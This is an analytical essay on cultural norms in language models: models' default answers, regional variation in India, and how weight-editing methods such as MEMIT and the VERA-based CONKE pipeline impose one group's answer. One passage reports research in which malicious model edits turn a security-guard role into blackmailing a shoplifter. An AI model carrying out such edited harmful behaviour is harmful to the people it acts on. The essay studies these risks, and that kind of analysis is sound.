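A second experiment suggests that part of the change comes from the language itself. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When they put all the questions to Claude Opus 4.6 in Turkish, the differences between its estimates for the four societies were 74% as large as those found in surveys, compared with 41% in English. Switching to Turkish is unlikely to have given the model new information about Brazil. When asked about each country in its own language, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the surveyed differences somewhat better than in English, but the improvement was within the margin of error. GPT-5 and Claude Opus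 4.6 did not improve.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide the clearest test because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For each scenario, the researchers compared each model's estimated difference between the two countries with the surveyed difference. A slope of 1 would mean that the model recovered the full difference, and 0 that it recovered none. The slopes ranged from −.02 to .10 in English and from −.19 to .06 in Arabic. Even with the country's name in the prompt, none of the models captured how Algerians and Saudis differ. This comparison covers only one pair of countries and at most 30 scenarios, but because both countries share a language, language could not help the models distinguish them.

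### The answer when nobody names a country

A model's default answer is the one it gives when a question names no country, region or group. It matters a great deal because many users never mention where they live. The researchers asked the four models to rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society, then compared each model's ratings with its estimates for the 90 named societies.

GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each came closest to their own estimate for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to its estimate for Australia, with the United States just behind. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also ranked near the top. In the models' estimates, between 39 and 80 other societies were closer than the United States to the average of the rest, so the match is not simply a result of the United States being typical.

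Each model's default resembles what the model predicts Americans would say, but the surveyed norms of several other countries are closer to it than those of the United States. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their surveyed norms were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

This can happen because a model's estimate of a country's norms may be very inaccurate. The default was only 0.11 to 0.20 points from the model's estimate for the United States, but estimates of a named society's norms were wrong by much more, 0.68 to 0.93 points on average. All four models also tended to rate behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, which may have moved the default away from the real American ratings and towards those of stricter societies.

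A model's default judgements may be wrong for users in Ohio as well as for users in Manila. An engineer trying to correct the model's bias might miss this by assuming the default is American and changing it only for Manila. The only way to find out whether the default is right for Ohio is to compare it with what people there say.

### Five regions of one country

Both the survey and the tests of models treat each society as a unit. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) instead compared five regions of India (North, South, East, West and Central). They asked five people in each region the same 611 questions about everyday life. A region had an agreed answer to a question only if at least four of its five respondents gave equivalent answers. The resulting benchmark, INDICA, contains the 515 questions that had an agreed answer in at least one region.

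Respondents within each of the five regions agreed on an answer to the same 132 questions, and that answer was the same in all five regions for 52 of them (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural commonsense in India is predominantly regional. For example, respondents in the North said the most common gift for new parents was jewellery, those in the South said bangles, and those in the East and West said clothes.

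The conclusion is probably right in direction, but the 39.4% figure is shaky. Five people are too few to represent South India, which contains several states and major languages. All 25 participants came through Prolific, an online recruitment service whose Indian users are probably more urban and more fluent in English than most of the country. The researchers also matched answers strictly, counting "bangles" and "jewellery" as different practices, as well as "silk" and "silk and cotton". Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions that both had answered, which makes India look less divided than the 39.4% does.

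On each of the other 383 questions, however, respondents in at least one region did not agree among themselves. In the East, four out of five people gave the same answer on only 53.6% of the 515 questions. Some of this disagreement may reflect vague questions, but some of it surely means that a region is also too large a unit.

Madhusudan and colleagues then put the questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and named the region each time. The models were fully correct on only 13.4% to 20.9% of the questions. Most of the other answers were partly correct, and 10.6% to 17.8% were wrong. The researchers examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 included too much. When asked which colours people in West India avoid, for example, models gave the expected answer, black on auspicious holidays, but added material about mourning, the new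 moon and particular weekdays. A user might not mind the extra detail, but it suggests, as the researchers argue, that the models were drawing on a general template of Indian customs and could not separate out the parts that applied to West India.

To find which regions' answers models choose by default, the researchers turned 79 questions that regions answered differently into multiple-choice questions that didn't mention a region. A model with no preference would choose each region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models chose answers from Central India (24.7% to 28.8%) and North India (22.4% to 26.1%) more often than that, and most chose answers from the East and West less often.

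Madhusudan and colleagues blame the dominance of Hindi in Indian text online, the way models split up words in less common languages, and the influence of Hindi films, but they did not test these explanations. The film explanation is doubtful because Bollywood is based in Mumbai, on the west coast, and the models neglected western India more than any other region.

### Countries and languages as stand-ins for culture

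Developers usually know a user's language and can often guess the country, so they have good reason to use one or the other as a proxy for culture. A country's name does carry some information, since national averages in the Global Study of Everyday Norms differ systematically. Someone with the survey data could use them to say how people in Sweden and Ethiopia judge swearing on a bus. But a developer who only adds the country's name to a prompt is relying on the model's knowledge of these differences, and models understate them and often get them wrong.

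National averages also hide the disagreement within countries that Borah and colleagues found. An average near zero could come from a society where everybody has mild opinions or from one split into two opposed groups, and the right answer for a user would differ between the two societies. The Global Study of Everyday Norms pools several Caribbean countries into one "society", presumably for practical reasons.

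Language is a worse guide than country to people's everyday judgements. Arabic is spoken in both Algeria and Saudi Arabia, while India has 22 official languages. An edit that applied whenever someone wrote in Arabic would treat Algerians and Saudis alike, and one that depended on Hindi would miss many Indians outside the North and Centre. English is the hardest case, since people in Manila, Mumbai and Ohio may all use it to ask the same question.

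A country is a better unit for grouping judgements where a national authority sets the rules or standards. In all five Indian regions, the answer was that tinted car windows are not allowed. Traffic and transport had the most agreement of any topic in INDICA, but answers matched across all five regions on only 22.6% of its questions. For food the figure was 6%, so an engineer who replaced the model's dinner answer with an "Indian" one would still have to choose a region.

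## How commonsense edits are made, and who decides what is wrong

Most of the methods researchers have tried for editing commonsense build on MEMIT, an algorithm that edits a model's weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for encyclopedic facts. MEMIT takes a list of target answers and calculates a change to the weights that makes the model give them. The judgement that an answer needs correcting has to come from elsewhere, such as a dataset's labels or a second model.

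### How MEMIT finds the layers to edit

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between words, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each word's hidden state, which is the set of numbers that represent the word at that layer.

MEMIT breaks a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". To find out which layers matter for recalling the object, Meng and colleagues use causal tracing, which measures the probability of "basketball" in three runs:

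1. In the clean run, the model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" as normal.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Michael Jordan", and "basketball" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability in the third run minus the probability in the second. If restoring one state raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, its effect would be 0.4. Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 501 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right. They then repeated the test with the MLPs held in their corrupted state. The effects shrank most in layers 3 to 8, which suggests that the MLPs there play a large part in recalling facts. MEMIT therefore edits those layers.

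### How MEMIT calculates the change

MEMIT first computes the hidden state the edit should produce, z = h + δ, where h is the current hidden state at the last word of the subject, in the last layer to be edited. To make the target answer likely, it adjusts δ in small steps by gradient descent, reducing the average of −log P(target answer) over several versions of the prompt. Each version begins with different random text so that the edit also works in other contexts.

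The next step is to change the weights so that the model produces z by itself. MEMIT treats a weight matrix W in each MLP as a kind of lookup table. The input is a key k, which encodes the subject, and the output Wk is a value m, which encodes what the model associates with that subject. The new matrix should keep the old key–value pairs and add the new ones, so MEMIT minimises the sum of squared errors ‖Wk − m‖² over both sets.

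Let K₀ and M₀ hold the old keys and values, one pair per column, and K₁ and M₁ the new ones. Meng and colleagues assume that training left the original weights W₀ at the best fit for the old pairs, which means that W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. The best fit for both sets, W₀ + Δ, must satisfy

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second and solving for Δ gives the update:

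**Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹**

- Δ is the change that MEMIT adds to the weights.
- R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the gap between the values the engineer wants and those the old weights produce.
- K₁ holds the keys of the edited subjects. The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the raised −1 means the inverse.
- C₀ stands for K₀K₀ᵀ, a summary of the old keys.

Nobody has a list of everything a model learned in training, so MEMIT estimates C₀ as λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text. For GPT-J, the sample is 100,000 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and λ is 15,000. A larger λ preserves old associations better but makes the edits less reliable.

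An example with single numbers shows the compromise. Suppose W₀ = 2, the key is 1 and the desired value is 5, so R = 3. If C₀ = 2, then Δ = 3 ÷ (2 + 1) = 1, and the new output is 3. If C₀ = 0.5, then Δ = 2 and the new output is 4, which is closer to the desired value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this compromise as the main difference from ROME, an earlier method that requires the new output to equal the desired value exactly.

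MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, starting with the lowest. In GPT-J, layer 3 closes about a sixth of the gap between h and z, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recalculates the hidden states after each layer because changing one layer affects all the layers above it.

Two parts of this procedure matter for common sense. The first is the use of Wikipedia text for C₀. The formula protects associations whose keys resemble those common in Wikipedia, and presumably gives less protection to subjects that Wikipedia seldom mentions. The second is the rule that no two edits in a list may have the same subject and relation but different objects. An engineer can't request edits that make Michael Jordan both a baseball player and a footballer, or that complete "A family dinner comes with" with both "rice" and "bread".

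After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J at once, the model preferred the false answer in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the researchers reworded the prompt. The share of related facts on which it preferred the true answer fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 edits to the same model one after another, and found that the damage to related facts grew steadily.

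### Adapting MEMIT to common sense

Gupta and colleagues made the first serious attempt to use MEMIT on commonsense judgements. Their models, GPT-2 Large and XL, had to label statements such as "A man swallows a paintball" true or false. Without training for this task, GPT-2 XL was right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and causal tracing found no pattern. The researchers therefore trained it on 1,225 labelled statements from the PEP3k dataset, which raised its accuracy to 77%. Tracing pointed to particular layers only after this training, so the dataset's labels had already influenced which statements the model classified as plausible before the researchers edited it.

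MEMIT-CSK, a version of MEMIT for commonsense statements, makes two changes, one of which is where in the sentence it edits. MEMIT edits at the subject because facts are mostly about the subject, but the plausibility of a man swallowing a paintball depends on the subject, the verb and the object. MEMIT-CSK can therefore edit at any of the three, whichever works best on a separate set of statements.

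The other change is to the choice of layers to edit. MEMIT takes the layer with the largest indirect effect and the four before it. Suppose the effects in layers 1 to 8 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. MEMIT would choose layers 1 to 5, whose average is 0.22. Layers 4 to 8 average 0.38, so MEMIT-CSK tries those as well. Together, the two changes raised GPT-2 XL's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 90.5 to 95.1 on the statements the researchers used to choose the settings.

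The more important test used 1,531 other PEP3k statements. The researchers compared editing with further fine-tuning and checked neighbouring statements whose labels should have stayed the same.

| Change to GPT-2 XL | F1 score | Errors corrected (%) | Correct answers spoiled (%) | Neighbours left unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.47 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning, stopped at the best point | 80.93 | 50.83 | 9.82 | 77.09 |
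| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 56.89 | 98.89 | 55.25 | 25.89 |
| Edit at the subject | 84.72 | 77.22 | 12.98 | 72.68 |
| Edit at the verb | 91.90 | 88.33 | 7.00 | 58.15 |
| Edit at the object | 86.69 | 72.78 | 8.97 | 57.96 |

The verb edit does well on every measure except locality, in the last column. Its score of 58.15% is poor because a model that answered true or false at random would match its earlier answers about half the time. Editing at the subject disturbed fewer neighbours but corrected fewer errors. The neighbours all belong to 265 statements that both GPT-2 models had got wrong, so this may be a harder test than a random sample.

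Portability was no better. After the verb edit, the model accepted 31.13% of the statements that explain the corrected judgements, the same share as before. The edit had mostly changed verdicts on particular sentences, with little sign that it had carried over to the reasons behind them.

In this experiment, an "error" is any disagreement with the dataset. PEP3k's 3,062 statements are about physical events, and annotators largely agreed on them, so culture probably matters little. A second dataset, 20Q, has 5,096 statements that crowd workers wrote while playing the guessing game Twenty Questions. Gupta and colleagues don't say where the annotators or the crowd workers lived. GPT-3 wrote the neighbouring statements, which the researchers cleaned by hand, so a language model also strongly influenced which judgements an edit ought to affect.

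### Editing whole sentences

True-or-false labels leave out much of what people mean by common sense. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) edits longer answers instead. It draws 15,600 examples from ATOMIC, a large crowdsourced collection of everyday events with their causes and consequences. In one example, "PersonX" is about to get married and so wants to "live happily ever after".

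The researchers traced where models store commonsense knowledge and found it scattered over many layers, in both the attention and MLP parts. Their method, DEM, therefore chooses layers separately for each edit. It compares the hidden state going into each layer with the one coming out, picks the three layers where the two differ most, and applies a MEMIT-style update to both parts of those layers.

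On GPT-J, DEM scored 60.3 for reliability, against 45.6 for MEMIT. Both scores are far lower than those for facts or true-or-false judgements. Attention seems to matter less than the tracing suggests. DEM's reliability fell by only 1.8 points when the researchers did not edit the attention parts, but by 41.5 points when they did not edit the MLPs.

Longer answers also give the annotators more influence. Somebody about to marry might want to live happily ever after, please both families or move out of a parent's house. ATOMIC's annotators supplied one of many reasonable answers, and DEM uses it as the target. GPT-4 then judges whether the edited model's answer is close enough, so the score also depends on which answers GPT-4 counts as equivalent.

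### Editing for one household

An edit can also serve people whose habits differ from the majority's. Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, imagine a small model running a home assistant. In a lactose-free household, "milk" might mean oat milk, and one family might use its butter knife as a screwdriver. The household could decide which facts its own assistant should use, and its edits would not change anyone else's copy.

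In the experiment, the edits came from GPT-4o-mini rather than from any household. Starting with everyday objects from a later version of ATOMIC, the model generated an unusual place for each one and then a use or property to match. It put the butter knife in a garage toolbox for tightening screws and a pillow in the freezer, where it became "cold and soothing". This produced 900 edits, and GPT-4o-mini also wrote the multiple-choice questions used to test them. Reddy and Kuo acknowledge that they had no large-scale human evaluation.

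They tested several methods on Llama 3.2 3B, applying 50 edits in a row. AlphaEdit performed best. It restricts the weight change to directions that the keys of protected knowledge don't use, which should leave the values for those keys unchanged.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| MEMIT | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
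| ROME | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

(MEMIT-CSK scored 0.81 to 0.87, but on the older GPT-2 XL, so the comparison isn't fair.)

The locality figures are hard to interpret because Reddy and Kuo give the unedited model a locality of zero, although it should score perfectly by the usual definition. The edits were also weaker than the reliability scores suggest. With AlphaEdit, the average probability of the new answer rose from 0.14 to 0.37 after one edit, then fell to 0.29 after 100. Still, this is the most promising use of commonsense editing for people with unusual habits, provided they write the target answers themselves.

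### Editing moral judgements

Other researchers edit what a model considers right, or what it would do. Huang, Tan and colleagues, in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, built BehaviorBench, a set of 1,001 moral scenarios from ten existing datasets. One kind of edit keeps the action and changes the model's judgment of it, for example from "wrong" to "acceptable", while the other keeps the situation and changes the action. In their example, a model playing a security guard detains a shoplifter and calls the authorities. After a malicious edit, it blackmails the shoplifter instead.

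The same methods work in both directions. The mathematical goal is to change only the chosen answers, but Huang and colleagues found that edits could also shift a model's moral decisions in other scenarios. An engineer who edits how a model judges one custom may therefore change how it judges others.

The source datasets and the researchers define "benevolent" and "malicious". Their definitions are easy to accept for blackmail, but harder to accept for the 101 scenarios that the benchmark classes as highly ambiguous, because an editor still has to pick one action as the target. One of the sources, Social Chemistry 101, consists of judgements about everyday social norms, on which societies are most likely to differ.

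### A pipeline that finds its own errors

All of these methods need somebody to supply the corrections. Zhang and colleagues built a system, CONKE, that automates most of this work. They argue that commonsense knowledge is too vast for people to check by hand, so they use a second model to decide what the first one got wrong.

The pipeline starts with everyday events from AbstractATOMIC, a dataset derived from ATOMIC. The model being tested completes each event with a cause, a consequence or something else related to it. VERA, a plausibility verifier, scores each completed statement from 0 to 1, and the system marks anything below 0.5 for editing. GPT-4o then turns each marked item into a more general idea and generates new examples of it, which yields about 160,000 pieces of knowledge. The researchers apply the edits with MEMIT, ROME or the memory-based method GRACE. They tested this on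 four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Shen and colleagues report a custom of bringing a gift on a visit in Romania, but not in the United States or Finland. Suppose a model is given the event "PersonX visits PersonY at home" and has to generate what PersonX needed to do beforehand. It outputs "buy a gift". VERA gives this a score of 0.42 (an invented figure), so the system marks it as an error, though a reader in Bucharest would probably see nothing wrong with it.

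The cut-off is a large part of the problem. *Vera* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the verifier's scores are well calibrated, so roughly 42% of the statements it scores at about 0.42 should have a "true" label. The system marks all of these statements for editing, but if the calibration holds for CONKE's statements too, more than two-fifths of them are fine by the standards of VERA's own data. Someone should be asked about statements that score near 0.5.

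### Where VERA's labels come from

Liu and colleagues trained VERA on about 7 million statements from 19 question-answering datasets and two collections of commonsense knowledge. They limit its scope to statements with an "objective, binary correctness label" that people can judge using widely held knowledge. "Visitors bring a gift" falls outside that scope unless it names a country, but VERA still scores such statements. Liu and colleagues suggest a separate check for statements outside VERA's scope, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such check in CONKE.

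Few of the 7 million labels come from a person judging the statement directly. Many come from multiple-choice questions that the researchers converted automatically, turning the marked answer into a true statement and every other option into a false one. This works well when the other options are absurd. But suppose a question asks what to do before visiting a friend, and the options include "call ahead", which is marked correct, and "buy a gift". The question's writer may have meant only that calling ahead was the better answer, yet "Before visiting a friend, you buy a gift" is labeled false in the training data.

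The training procedure reinforces this. Part of it compares the statements from each question and rewards VERA for preferring the single correct one:

L = −log( e^z* ÷ Σ e^z )

Here z is VERA's raw score for a statement, z\* is the raw score of the statement marked correct, and the sum covers all the statements from that question. If VERA rates calling ahead and buying a gift as equally plausible, with a raw score of 3 each (0.95 on the scale from 0 to 1), the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Training can reduce this loss only by separating the two scores, and another part of the procedure directly penalises a high score for the statement marked false. VERA therefore learns to treat one of two acceptable customs as a mistake.

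Computers made most of the other false statements. For each entry in the knowledge collections, the researchers replaced the subject with three random ones and labelled the results false, so about three-quarters of the statements from these sources are labelled false. They admit that some of these may be true, which could easily happen when one nationality is swapped for another in a sentence about food. For nine of the question-answering datasets, they also had a small language model suggest 50 answers to each question and labelled up to three of the least likely ones false. That model could rate a custom unlikely only because it rarely appears in English text.

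The human labels have limits too. Liu and colleagues list the datasets but not the countries of the people who wrote or labelled the questions. They also warn that the data may be biased and that VERA has no training on moral questions.

VERA was nonetheless a good verifier for its time. It was right on about 82% to 86% of questions across three groups of tests, and it beat the versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT the researchers compared it with. It still made plain mistakes, such as scoring "It is possible to draw a diagonal line in a triangle" at 0.80. The researchers describe it as a prototype "not designed for making real-world decisions". A newer model would surely make fewer such errors, but if its developers trained it on the same labels, it could reproduce the preference for one custom more accurately.

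### From one judgement to many

A marked item needs a new answer. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they choose each target answer, but it presumably comes from the labelled examples in AbstractATOMIC and a related dataset, with additions from GPT-4o. In the hypothetical case, the new answer is "ask whether PersonY is free".

GPT-4o now generalises "visits PersonY at home" to "makes a social visit" and produces new examples, such as going to a housewarming, seeing grandparents at New Year or visiting a colleague who has just had a baby. The edit applies "ask whether they are free" to all of them. Even many Americans, who may not expect a gift on an ordinary visit, would bring one to a housewarming.

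This step is sensible because changing one belief and leaving related ones alone can make a model inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues want the correction to reach every case it should, and when they left the step out, VERA gave the edited models' answers lower scores. For "Soil absorbs oil", extending the correction to grease and garden dirt is clearly useful. For a custom, how many other situations the edit changes depends on which general idea GPT-4o chooses. It could have chosen "visits a friend briefly", which would not have affected the housewarming.

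If the researchers use MEMIT, the new answer applies to every user of that copy of the model, including those in Bucharest. With other training data, VERA might instead have rated the gift as correct and "bring nothing" as the error, and the pipeline would have imposed the Romanian custom on Finns.

### Who decides that an edit has worked

To measure success, Zhang and colleagues gave the edited models new events and used VERA to score the answers. Apart from a small human check, VERA's scores determined both which answers counted as wrong and whether the edited models had improved. In the hypothetical case, VERA might now score "ask whether PersonY is free" at 0.81, which would count as a gain in plausibility.

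Zhang and colleagues also used five established benchmarks, and the best edited model improved on all of them. These tests are not fully independent of the edits, because VERA's training data include material from four of the five (CommonsenseQA, PhysicalIQA, SocialIQA and WinoGrande). The researchers tested on different questions from the same datasets, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers. But VERA had learned what the datasets' creators tend to mark as correct, and the edits could pass those judgements on to the model.

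In the fifth benchmark, Abductive NLI, a model chooses which of two explanations better fits a short story. VERA was not trained on it, yet the gain there was among the largest, which suggests that the edits improved the model's reasoning to some extent. But all five benchmarks count only one answer to each question as correct, so a model that has learned both customs scores no higher than one that has learned only the custom the authors had in mind.

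## Why one edited answer can favour one group

An edit can make a model less useful to some people even when the target answer is true and the engineer means well. The argument has four steps:

1. Some commonsense questions have different right answers for different groups.
2. An edit makes one answer more probable at the expense of the others.
3. Users often don't say which group their question is about.
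4. So some users get the edited answer although it is wrong for them.

Each step is open to dispute. A good test is the question Madhusudan and colleagues asked in India about the most common gift for new parents. The answer was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery and sweets in Central India.

### Whether the right answers really differ

A sceptic could say that a complete question has only one right answer. The answer to "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" is "bangles", whether somebody asks in Chennai or Oslo. On this view the regions don't disagree, and the question without "In South India" is just incomplete.

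This is correct, but the argument still holds. An engineer who edits the answer to the short question still has to pick one region's gift, and everyone who types that question may get it. The first step requires only that the right answer to what people type depends on details they leave out.

Bangles are jewellery, so a guest in the South who follows the advice "jewellery" may well bring a suitable present. But the advice doesn't help a guest in the East, where the answer was clothes. The problem also goes beyond India and gifts. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of AI commonsense benchmarks in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers.

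### What an edit takes from the other answers

In an invented example, a model answers the short question with "jewellery" 45% of the time, "clothes" 30%, "bangles" 15% and "sweets" 10%. An engineer then edits the model so that it answers "jewellery" 95% of the time. The combined share of the other three answers falls from 55% to 5%. If they shrink in proportion, each falls to one-eleventh of its old value: "clothes" to 2.7%, "bangles" to 1.4% and "sweets" to 0.9%.

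A region's match is the probability that the model gives an answer that fits that region. Either of Central India's two gifts counts as right, so the region's match is the sum of their probabilities, which is .45 + .10 = .55 before the edit and .96 after it. The table also shows what would have happened if the engineer had raised "clothes" to .95 instead.

| | North | South | East and West (each) | Central | Average of the five regions |
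|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | .45 | .15 | .30 | .55 | .35 |
| "Jewellery" raised to .95 | .95 | .01 | .03 | .96 | .40 |
| "Clothes" raised to .95 | .03 | .01 | .95 | .04 | .40 |

A developer who looked only at the average would call the jewellery edit an improvement, although three of the five regions now almost never get a fitting answer. The clothes edit has the same average but favours the opposite regions, so the average is no basis for choosing between them.

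The result depends partly on how strictly answers must match. If "jewellery" also counts as right for the South, the jewellery edit raises the average from .44 to .59 and the South gains too, but the East and West lose as much as before.

It also depends on how one combines the regions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas for combining people's scores with an adjustable dislike of inequality, α:

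w = ( (1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is one person's score (in this case, one region's match), and n is the number of scores. When α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, which rises from .35 to .40 after the jewellery edit. When α = 1, it gives the geometric mean, which falls from .32 to .10. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off region counts, and its match falls from .15 to .014. Even a moderate concern for equality is therefore enough to reject this edit.

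Real edits can be about as strong as the invented one. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that three unedited models gave facts they had already learned an average probability of .39 to .52. After being edited with three common methods, the models gave the new facts .65 to .99.

The same experiment supports an objection to the second step, because it showed that this excess is avoidable. When the researchers stopped the optimisation as soon as the target became the most probable answer, edited facts had average probabilities of only .14 to .61, and the edits generally worked better. In the gift example, stopping a clothes edit at that point would leave "clothes" and "jewellery" at about .39 each and "bangles" at .13. The average match would be .36, and no region would lose much.

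That is a real improvement, but it works only if the product samples from its possible answers. If it always outputs the most probable one, a tiny lead for "clothes" is enough to give everybody that answer. (The unedited model would already have told everybody "jewellery".)

Methods such as MEMIT optimise for a higher probability of the target answer without specifying which answers should become less likely. The added probability could come from answers that suit nobody, such as "a used car", rather than from another region's answer, but these methods don't require that. The increase can also affect other questions. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reports that edited models often gave the target answer to related questions where it was wrong.

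### What users leave out

Many questions to language models are incomplete. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 3,580 queries from five collections used to test models. Three models agreed in labelling 1,881 of them (53%) as needing more context. The missing details included the user's location and cultural background, but also their expertise and preferred answer length. Culture must therefore matter for a smaller share of the queries, and test queries may differ from everyday ones.

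A model might infer the missing context from the language of the question, but countries as different as Algeria and Saudi Arabia share a language. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, without naming one. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses on average, though it was correct for the relevant countries only 26% of the time. More often than not, the models gave it alongside a correct local answer rather than in place of one. Among countries that share a language, the models favoured the populous ones. In Spanish, for instance, answers that fitted Mexico and Spain came up too often, and those for Honduras and Bolivia too rarely.

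Other clues work better. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations in which users mentioned, say, a French shop or a phone number in the French format. After one such clue, the best models identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they almost always did. They were much less likely to use that country's units of measurement in their answers. Telling models to infer the user's background before answering closed this gap for the larger ones.

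This is the strongest evidence against the third step, because it suggests that a developer could fix much of the problem with a better prompt. But the researchers chose units because countries standardise them. Gifts aren't standardised, so knowing that a user is Indian doesn't settle the gift question.

Users may also learn to say more about themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. As they gained experience, 81% of them had a larger share of conversations classed as "expressing" rather than getting a task done. One possible explanation in the paper is that users found they got better answers when they gave personal context, though the model may just have become better at eliciting it.

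A model could suggest the wrong gift even if it had its user's location. Someone in Chennai who is about to visit a colleague's family in Delhi needs the North Indian answer, but clues about the user point to the South Indian one.

### Whether anybody is misled

One might doubt that the fourth step describes much harm, because people usually know their own customs. A woman from Chennai who reads that the usual gift is jewellery, for example, can ignore the advice and buy bangles.

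But the people who ask often don't know the answer, such as newcomers, future in-laws and people invited by a colleague from elsewhere. They can't easily spot the mistake, and the model's response may not indicate that it is a guess. *LUCid* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers depend on location, and most responses assumed a Western setting without mentioning that the answer varied.

A model could avoid this by asking the user which region they mean. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised the ambiguous ones, commonly 60% to 80% of the time. When simply given the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and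 current ones may ask more often.

The fourth step holds for a weight edit that acts on every query, but it would fail for a conditional edit that reliably applied only to questions about the North.

### Declining to edit is also a choice

Even if all four steps are right, a critic can object that the unedited model was already unfair. In the example, it gives a fitting answer 55% of the time for Central India and 15% for the South, although nobody chose that difference. Real models also favour Central and North India. An engineer who leaves such a model unedited to avoid taking sides preserves those regions' advantage.

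Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position and doing nothing favours the stronger side. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls thought it was "undoubtedly impossible" for the state to be neutral in its effects, since institutions such as schools inevitably influence what people come to value.

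The critic is right that leaving a model alone is not neutral, but an edit can still be worse than none. Fisher and colleagues, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so an edit can make a model more or less even-handed. The jewellery edit widens the gap between the best-served and worst-served regions from .40 to .95. If the engineer instead raised "bangles" from .15 to .33, the South's match would rise to .33, the lowest match in any region would be .24, and the gap would shrink to .20.

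An edit therefore corrects an imbalance when it helps the groups that the default answer serves badly without leaving other groups badly served instead. It deepens the imbalance when its target is already the favoured answer. Correcting an imbalance can lower the average match, as the bangles edit does, from .35 to .32. Deciding whether the correction justifies that drop requires a judgement about fairness, which no editing algorithm provides.

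The engineer also needs to know which culture, if any, the default favours, and intuition is unreliable here. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produce with and without a named culture. For time, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones, but across all the concepts tested the default did not consistently favour one culture. Miao and colleagues also found mixed results. Without any clues about a user's country, models mostly guessed the United States, yet they preferred metric units.

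An engineer is more likely to hear about errors in a default answer from users who complain. If users in Delhi complain and users in Chennai don't, the resulting edit may help those the model already served best.

### Four possible targets

A single answer is not the only thing a developer can aim for. Sorensen and colleagues define three alternatives, which they call kinds of pluralism:

- **A range (Overton pluralism).** The model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the set of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
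- **A fitted answer (steerable pluralism).** The model gives the answer that suits a stated group, value or point of view.
- **Answers in proportion (distributional pluralism).** The model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

These targets do well or badly depending on whether the question is about a physical fact, a custom or a harmful custom.

| Target | Does soil absorb oil? | What is the usual gift for new parents? | Should I hit my son when he misbehaves? |
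|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Works well | Wrong for some regions | Works well if the answer is no |
| A range | Suggests a dispute where there is none | Works well if it says which gift goes with which region | May present hitting as a reasonable option |
| A fitted answer | Adds nothing | Best, if the model knows the region and its custom | Could recommend hitting wherever most parents approve of it |
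| Answers in proportion | Repeats people's mistakes | Often wrong for the person asking | Recommends hitting as often as the population does |

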